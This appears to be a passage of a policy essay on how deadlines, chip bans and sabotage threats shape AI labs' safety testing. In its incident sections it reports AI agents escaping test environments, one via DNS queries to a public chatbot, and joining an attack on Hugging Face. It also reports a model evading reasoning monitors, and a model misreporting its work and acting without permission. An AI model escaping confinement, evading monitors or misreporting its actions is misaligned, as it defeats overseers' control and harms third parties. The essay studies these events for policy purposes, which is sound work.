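By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had less than a week before the planned launch. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

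The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become if somebody retrained them for a harmful purpose, such as making a virus spread more easily. The company had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. It also ran some safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said after the launch that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time".

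In the earlier calculation for a lone developer, the risk that testing removes depends on the rate of testing multiplied by the time spent. To remove as much risk in one week as in six months, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation could plausibly achieve that speedup for a fixed list of questions that a computer asks and marks. It is much less plausible for red-teaming, or for finding the kind of fault that took testers two months to find.

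Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI changed its written rules so that it no longer treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk to test for before release. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the change on persuasion was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher outside the company told the magazine that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

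The researcher has a point, but developers short of time are also tempted to drop tests with unclear answers. Once a developer removes a test from its rules, nobody can accuse it of skipping that test at the next launch.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published the model card, a summary of its abilities and safety tests, three weeks later. The card was six pages long, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. Google said it had tested and red-teamed the model before the release, and that the card was not yet due because the release was experimental. But people could already use the model, so calling the release experimental did not change the harm it might do. Google published the card late, but there is no evidence that it shortened any tests.

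### Faster launches and a withdrawn promise

OpenAI's management has confirmed that the pace increased. In July 2026 the company merged its safety teams into its research division, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at the end of the month. Research chief Mark Chen announced the merger in a memo, quoted in the aidatumpoint newsletter's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". The stated reason for the merger, quoted by The Next Web, was a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That could help safety staff if it lets them object earlier, but it could also leave them reporting to the people whose schedule they are holding up.

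David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports the more specific criticism that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

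Chen and Robinson agree about the speed but disagree about how it affects safety. Robinson is only one witness and was leaving unhappy, but few people could have been better placed to observe 12 consecutive launches. No known source gives the number of days of testing for each launch, which would do much to settle the disagreement.

From 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. It revised that policy in February 2026, softening its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new version, TIME reported, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders both considered it ahead in the race and thought the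 risk of catastrophe significant. The company also promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

In this revision, Anthropic gave up a commitment to stop at a point fixed in advance. Such a commitment matters most when a developer is tempted to carry on, which is also when a threatened cutoff would put the most pressure on it. The new condition is narrow, because a developer that is in second place, or believes it is, no longer has to wait. The revision did not shorten any evaluations, and the new reports may have added some work.

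Safety work inside AI laboratories before launch has received less attention. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on September 29 that models in internal use often "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also said that too little red-teaming and disabled safeguards were potentially a factor in recent incidents, but did not name any (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

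OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models ran without the usual safeguards in tests that went wrong. They may have had a good reason, since testers can't measure everything a model can do while a filter is blocking part of it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI switched off its production safeguards as part of its test procedure, and later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Chan's remarks are therefore better evidence of weak internal protection than of haste. Still, a developer in a hurry could easily neglect such protection, because outsiders seldom learn about it until something escapes.

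### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's most serious incident came to light in July 2026. Thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes what followed at OpenAI, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) covers a similar pause at Anthropic.

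| From | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | One kind of training on models meant for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions during tests |
| August | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until September 3 | Signs of critical hacking ability |
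| Late September | OpenAI | Use of its most capable models | Up to about four weeks | Another escape from a test |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on hold after the two weeks ended.

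During the summer pause, OpenAI had to ration its machines. Many projects involving Astra, including safety research, could not restart until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. This is an encouraging example, and the closest known Western parallel to a developer deciding what to run after a cutoff. But OpenAI had imposed the shortage on itself for safety reasons and expected it to end. A developer that had permanently lost its chips while a rival kept buying them might put its next model ahead of safety work.

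OpenAI announced its improved controls on August 18. On September 20 an agent got out again by sending queries to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. Kahn took this as a sign that the earlier improvements were insufficient. OpenAI would now restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that training had resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and how they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Testers with less time might well have missed some of these.

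In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The pause and the argument against pausing probably overlapped, at least for different models, so a developer's statements about slowing down are a poor guide to what it is doing.

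Both companies also had commercial reasons to look careful. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and they could have lost customers after a second breach. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

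#### Astra and its successor

OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Before releasing the model 27 days later, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, isolated its own internal systems more strictly and added monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a new alignment evaluation that models must pass before staff can use them.

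The same overview reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it had seen these problems mainly in tests designed to provoke them and that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. Selected organisations got access first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming days", which left little time to learn from the first group.

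Zeff (2026) reports in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after researchers raised problems in internal testing. The model could complete harder tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

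OpenAI compressed its tests in 2024 to release GPT-4o before a rival's conference, but in 2026 it cancelled a model on the eve of its own conference. Its managers may have become more careful after the escapes that summer, but OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling this time. It had released the previous Astra only 25 days earlier and expected its next models to be more capable still. The cancelled model's faults, which included misreporting its work, would also have annoyed customers.

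A threatened cutoff would remove much of that comfort. If OpenAI had expected to lose its computing before it could train another model, dropping GPT-6.1 Astra would have meant giving up its last chance at a better product. The cancellation shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result when it can wait for its next model, but not whether it would do so without one.

Outside researchers mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

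### The petition to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the petition within hours.

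OpenAI and Anthropic then each paused some of their work without any such framework. These pauses are evidence against the strongest reading of the petition, that a laboratory can't slow down at all unless its rivals do, but they fit a weaker reading quite well. Neither company stopped entirely, and a pause of two or four weeks in part of a company's training is short compared with the delay that would follow if alignment research needed another year. Each may also have found it easier to pause because its main rival was dealing with similar incidents.

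The petition is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe about competition, but much weaker evidence of how much competition shortens testing. Signing it required little sacrifice, and a common rule would spare each company the embarrassment of going first. Some signers have gone further in public. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Pachocki wrote three days after Astra's release that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The same article quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

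Bessent applied the signers' reasoning to countries. Each side can truthfully say it has a rival, but in these statements neither Bessent nor the signers said how much testing any developer would add if the rival disappeared.

### The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to let the US military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. If it refused, it could lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon could designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military contractors' work. Officials also said they might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply.

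Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to switch, and Hegseth announced the designation. In a later court filing, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August.

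The terms of this conditional threat gave Anthropic little reason to hurry. The Pentagon didn't ask for a new model, so finishing one early would not have helped. Anthropic could end the threat at once by dropping the two restrictions, which limited how customers used Claude and did not involve safety work on the model itself, such as evaluations or fixes. Three days would also have been too short to change a training schedule. The lost revenue could matter later, because a company that needs to replace income may want its next product sooner.

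The formal penalties would have affected Anthropic's customers and contracts. Hegseth's announcement went further and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Amazon and Google, which both provide Anthropic with computing, are military contractors. If the government had been able to enforce the statement as written, Anthropic would have lost that supply. Anthropic argued that the law gave Hegseth no such power, and within about a week Amazon, Google and Microsoft had said they would keep offering Claude for work outside defence. No known account describes what Anthropic did about its computing supply in the meantime.

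Anthropic published its softer safety policy on the same day that Hegseth set the deadline. Some people have connected the two, but no evidence so far links them beyond the shared date. TIME reported that the company had decided on the change over the preceding months, and a person familiar with the matter told CNN that it was unrelated to the deadline. Kaplan explained the change by referring to competitors.

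Later events don't show an effect on testing either. In April, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model without making it generally available, and began moving about 150 product engineers to security work. Both steps count against the idea that the dispute made Anthropic less careful, but the model's hacking ability is enough to explain them.

### Which safety work gives way first

Safety work with no fixed minimum is the easiest for developers to cut when they are short of time. They can give outside testers a week instead of three months, have red-teamers try fewer attacks, or skip the second look at a result, and still truthfully say that they did outside testing and red-teaming. They can cut back a staged release in the same way. To find most of these cuts, a researcher would need to know the hours and dates of the work as well as the types of test listed in a developer's safety report.

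Developers short of time may also cut unusual tests that need a lot of preparation. OpenAI's promised tests of models retrained for harmful purposes required extra training and specialist knowledge, so they were obvious candidates to cut. Developers also publish test results late, as happened with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay does no direct harm if the developer has finished its tests, but it prevents outsiders from noticing in time that something is missing.

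Developers short of time have at least run their basic tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's team finished its list of tests even in the rush to launch GPT-4o. Developers will probably still run automated tests under most deadlines.

Developers have been less dependable about acting on bad results. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on deception, but released the original Astra, which did better overall despite being harder to monitor. Developers seem more likely to stop when a result is clearly worse than when they have to weigh a new danger against other improvements. The pauses in training also followed incidents, whereas Anthropic's advance commitment to stop had been weakened before its incidents came to light.

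These cases mostly involve a shortage of time, whereas a chip ban would make compute scarce. An older case suggests what could happen then. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team's leaders had left, that the team never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody was threatening OpenAI's supply at the time, and the team went short because of ordinary competition with OpenAI's other teams.

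Safety work now needs more compute than it did then. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, or roughly one extra chip for every five running the model. After a chip ban, monitoring would compete with training and paying customers for a fixed stock of chips.

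## Policy arguments over whether threats slow or hurry an AI project

Some strategists want governments to threaten AI projects to slow them down. If threats make developers hurry instead, the plan could backfire. The people debating this plan mostly disagree about whether such threats would work, and pay much less attention to what a threatened developer would do with the time it had left.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

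Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so other states would sabotage the project. Because every state can foresee this, none should dare to rush for superiority. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

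The saboteurs would begin with spying. If that wasn't enough, they could secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack data centres over the internet and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. A state could try to protect its chips by burying them deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that such a site could take three to five times as long to build.

A threat to disable a project is harsher than a chip ban because it puts at risk the machines a developer is already running, and possibly the half-trained model too. The argument for deterrence depends on states being sure that rivals will disable a project "before it nears completion". A state that is sure of this has no reason to start. But a state that sees a fair chance of finishing before rivals act has a reason to go faster, and it could drop safety work, among other things, to save time.

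Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that fears a rival's breakthrough may be tempted to attack early, before it loses the ability to stop the project. Their chapter on deterrence does not consider whether the threatened project would hurry too.

### Could a project finish before anyone acts?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, agrees that states would respond. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the threat has no workable red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, because a decisive advantage might follow very soon after. Progress towards the line is also gradual, so there may be no clear moment when a developer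 crosses it. Foreign spies would have to judge abilities that even the developers can't predict.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise the same difficulties and add that a state might hide its project or spread it over many sites. They also doubt that others would believe the threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a saboteur would be taking an enormous risk. A developer that thinks the threat is a bluff has no reason to stop or hurry because of it.

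How much the other objections matter depends on how long the final push would take. Suppose rivals find and disable a project at a constant hazard rate. The table gives the chance that the project finishes first. (The hazard rates are invented.)

| Hazard of sabotage per month | Push lasts two weeks | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

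The highest hazard would stop almost any project that needs months, though a two-week push would still have a better than one-in-three chance of finishing. The middle row is the most worrying because a state that expected to need a year would have almost no chance, but cutting the work to three months would raise its chance to 41 percent. The state might then give up, or it might drop everything slow, including most safety work. MIRI thinks the stakes could make states very determined, because each may believe that the alternative is domination or destruction.

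MIRI comes closest to making the deadline argument explicitly. It warns that uncertainty about AI could make states cautious or lead to "preemptive risk-taking to avoid perceived inevitable doom", but it doesn't say that the risks would include skipping tests. Wildeford and Delaney at most imply the argument. They suggest that the United States could respond to threats of sabotage by protecting its projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation, but they don't discuss whether it would also try to finish sooner.

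MIRI also objects that sabotage would only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer that discovered tampering could return to an earlier checkpoint. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly.

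That makes sabotage a weak deterrent, but it also gives developers little reason to hurry. In the earlier calculation for a lone developer, the threat of losing everything halved the testing time, while the threat of a six-month freeze shortened it by less than a month. If MIRI is right about what sabotage can do, the critics have less reason to fear that threatening it will make developers rush.

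### The defenders' answer

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. They added that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, so sabotage could have a lasting effect without destroying every data centre.

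Some proponents of deterrence deny that it needs a precise red line. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying exactly what would count, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state can easily avoid attacking a power grid, but an AI developer moves towards any limit on capability just by doing its ordinary work. A developer that doesn't know where the limit is has to treat the whole project as being at risk, much as it would under a threatened supply cutoff with no date.

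Hendrycks and Khoja make a better argument about states that race despite the threat. They would threaten only especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to give even a racing state a reason to choose safer ones. Such a conditional threat could slow the most dangerous part of a project without hurrying the rest. But the problem of visibility returns, because the saboteur has to be able to tell which methods the state is using. If the state expects an attack whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to be careful.

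They also argue that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. That could slow the project even if nobody attacked it. The spending could also leave less for testing, particularly if managers put research first.

### Agreement before the chips arrive

MIRI's remedy is to draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies and inspectors can watch factories and buildings more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Drawing the line there would also mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of AI's benefits.

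Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement also works at this early stage, but it relies on consent, whereas sabotage would coerce a state whose project was already under way. The timing matters because, in the lone developer's case, a threat made before it had spent its money could stop the project, while one made after training hurried it. An agreement also tells the developer exactly what it must do to keep its supply.

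Such an agreement does less to constrain a state that already has enough chips or can make its own. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary halts in general. They argue that militaries want some of the abilities a halt would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think treaties must be backed by force, so they see sabotage as a way to secure inspections as well as an alternative to them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to threaten sabotage.

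### Export controls as leverage

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. It reasons that a shortage of chips makes China less likely to win a race, so China has more to gain from a joint slowdown. A longer lead could also let American developers slow down on their own without being overtaken.

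The bargaining part of this argument holds only if the government imposing a restriction is willing to lift it in return for something. If the United States keeps its controls whatever China does, China won't get any chips by slowing down. In the 2025 truce over chips and rare earths, each government had restrictions it could suspend.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, recommends instead that the United States first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American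 lead. On that view, chip controls can provide some time but can't replace an agreement.

The opposing view is that denying China chips encourages racing. Most of the reasoning comes from MIRI, which says that states will pursue superintelligence much harder if they believe a rival might get there first. Export controls help American developers get there first, so they could strengthen that belief in Beijing. Each new restriction also makes another seem more likely, which gives Chinese developers a reason to use their present supply quickly. MIRI doesn't draw this conclusion and favours restrictions on chips, so the argument about deadlines is only implied by its reasoning.

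Past controls give limited support to the view that threats hurry AI projects. Chinese companies hurried to buy chips, but reports since the 2026 rule describe delayed model releases. But this evidence is about companies. A government that feared falling behind permanently might respond with funding and secrecy, and release dates would reveal little about either.

### How the terms of a threat change its effect

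Short notice of a cutoff can be riskier than no notice. With no notice of a total cutoff, the lone developer couldn't release its model, so it would have nothing to rush. With one month's notice, it would release the model at an accepted risk of 12 percent. Seven months' notice would leave its testing unchanged. The 90 days in the US rule of November 2026 would also press a developer to rush if it had just finished training on rented chips and had no other source of them.

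A government can cut off supplies without warning effectively only once, because developers would then expect the next cutoff at any time and test less on every project. The United States already weakened confidence in its notice periods in 2023, when it ended the 30-day window for Nvidia's chips after six days.

The effect of a threat depends at least as much on which input it targets. A ban on new chips barely affects a finished model, while sabotage could destroy both the model and the machines. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes a third possibility, stealing the rival's model to narrow the gap between the two states. Theft doesn't stop a project, but it makes finishing first less valuable. In Qi's release game, firms wait longer when the first to release gets a smaller advantage, so a threat of theft might slow a project where a threat of destruction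 would hurry it. But theft would also give the model to a second state, which might be less careful.

Conditions can reverse the effect, as the earlier calculation showed, provided the supplier checks test results at release and guarantees supply until then.

A supplier could also exempt safety work from a cutoff by letting the developer keep some chips for evaluations. This might achieve little, because a developer that can't sell its model after the cutoff will still want to release it before then, and the protected tests will come too late. To avoid this, the exemption would also have to cover a limited release of any model that passed the tests.

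### Rules that fix the testing time

Another approach is to make developers wait without restricting their supply. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on the LessWrong forum in November 2026 (annawang, 2026), proposed that a developer should file a short digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of calendar days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

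Developers could keep training during the wait. According to annawang, blocking further training would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but only to deal with a specific incident.

A compulsory 60-day wait reduces what a developer gains by skipping tests, because a six-week evaluation during the wait takes staff and chips but adds no delay. The rule doesn't ensure that the tests are good, and developers might declare an AI system ready early to start the wait sooner, as in Qi's model. If a supply cutoff would fall within the 60 days, the developer would also have a strong motive to break the rule or invent an emergency.

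Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment not to use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models for the first 14 days after training. Other internal uses can begin at once. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, and links the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its safeguards.

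Häggström calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate, supposing that superintelligence might be six model generations away once AI can improve itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were limited because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

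Gould and Bostock present it as a weakness that the wait slows developers so little, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. For safety testing under pressure, this is partly a strength, because a developer that loses so little time has little reason to cheat, and the wait still provides 60 days for tests on every new model.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that a model must spend at least 90 days in public use before it can help build its successor. This would give users three months to find faults. But the 90 days would start only on release, so a developer in a hurry would have a new reason to release early, and the rule would need a separate minimum for testing before release. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns of the opposite mistake of delaying public release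 while development and internal use continue.

#### The 30-day window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would get access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, notes that the framework is voluntary and the order requires no licence.

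Industry pressure seems to have shortened the review window. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the White House settled on 30, according to 王's *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (2026), an article in the Chinese military press. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review.

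Thirty days is a maximum, so the order doesn't guarantee any testing time. A developer facing a cutoff could apparently offer the government a few days, or decline to take part. The detailed framework might say more. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that, according to an official, the administration had finished it. But Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System*, that the government had still not published the framework and that nobody outside the government could be sure which models it covered.

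### Would announcing a limit cause a rush?

A rule that takes effect on a future date gives developers a reason to act before then. That reason is stronger when they would lose more by missing the date.

If a government announced a minimum of three months' testing for every later release, the lone developer would not have to change anything, because it already tests for 6.5 months. A developer under so much pressure from rivals that it discounts the future at 20 percent a month instead of 2 would normally test for 2.5 months and accept a risk of 5.7 percent. The rule would make it test for three months, which would lower its accepted risk to 4.5 percent.

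The developer might release a little early to avoid the rule. But if it had to stop testing before about 2.1 months to release before the rule began, it would do better to wait and comply. At worst, the announcement would raise its accepted risk to 7.1 percent, and only if its model was nearly ready when the rule began. Unlike a short compulsory wait, a ban on all later releases would affect timing in the same way as a total cutoff, and it would be far more dangerous. If the ban began one month after training ended, this developer would release at an accepted risk of 12 percent.

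A limit on training would move the rush to an earlier stage. If a treaty capped the size of training runs from next January, developers would try to start or finish their largest runs in December. This would most endanger the safety work they do before training, such as the written risk assessment, and the security of hastily assembled data centres.

A limit that took effect at once would avoid this. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap on the share of compute that developers use for capabilities research with a rule that they use only older models for that research, because the cap would slow them immediately and the rule would matter more in the long run. But lawmakers usually debate in public for months, so people seldom fail to see a law coming. Oil prices, for example, moved with the odds on the Waxman-Markey climate bill,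 although Congress never passed it. Anthropic delayed its next training run while it was calling for legislation, but it was following its own proposal, and its rivals may see the same debate as a reason to hurry. Lawmakers could at least reduce the reward for finishing models before the rule takes effect by applying it to every model still in use.
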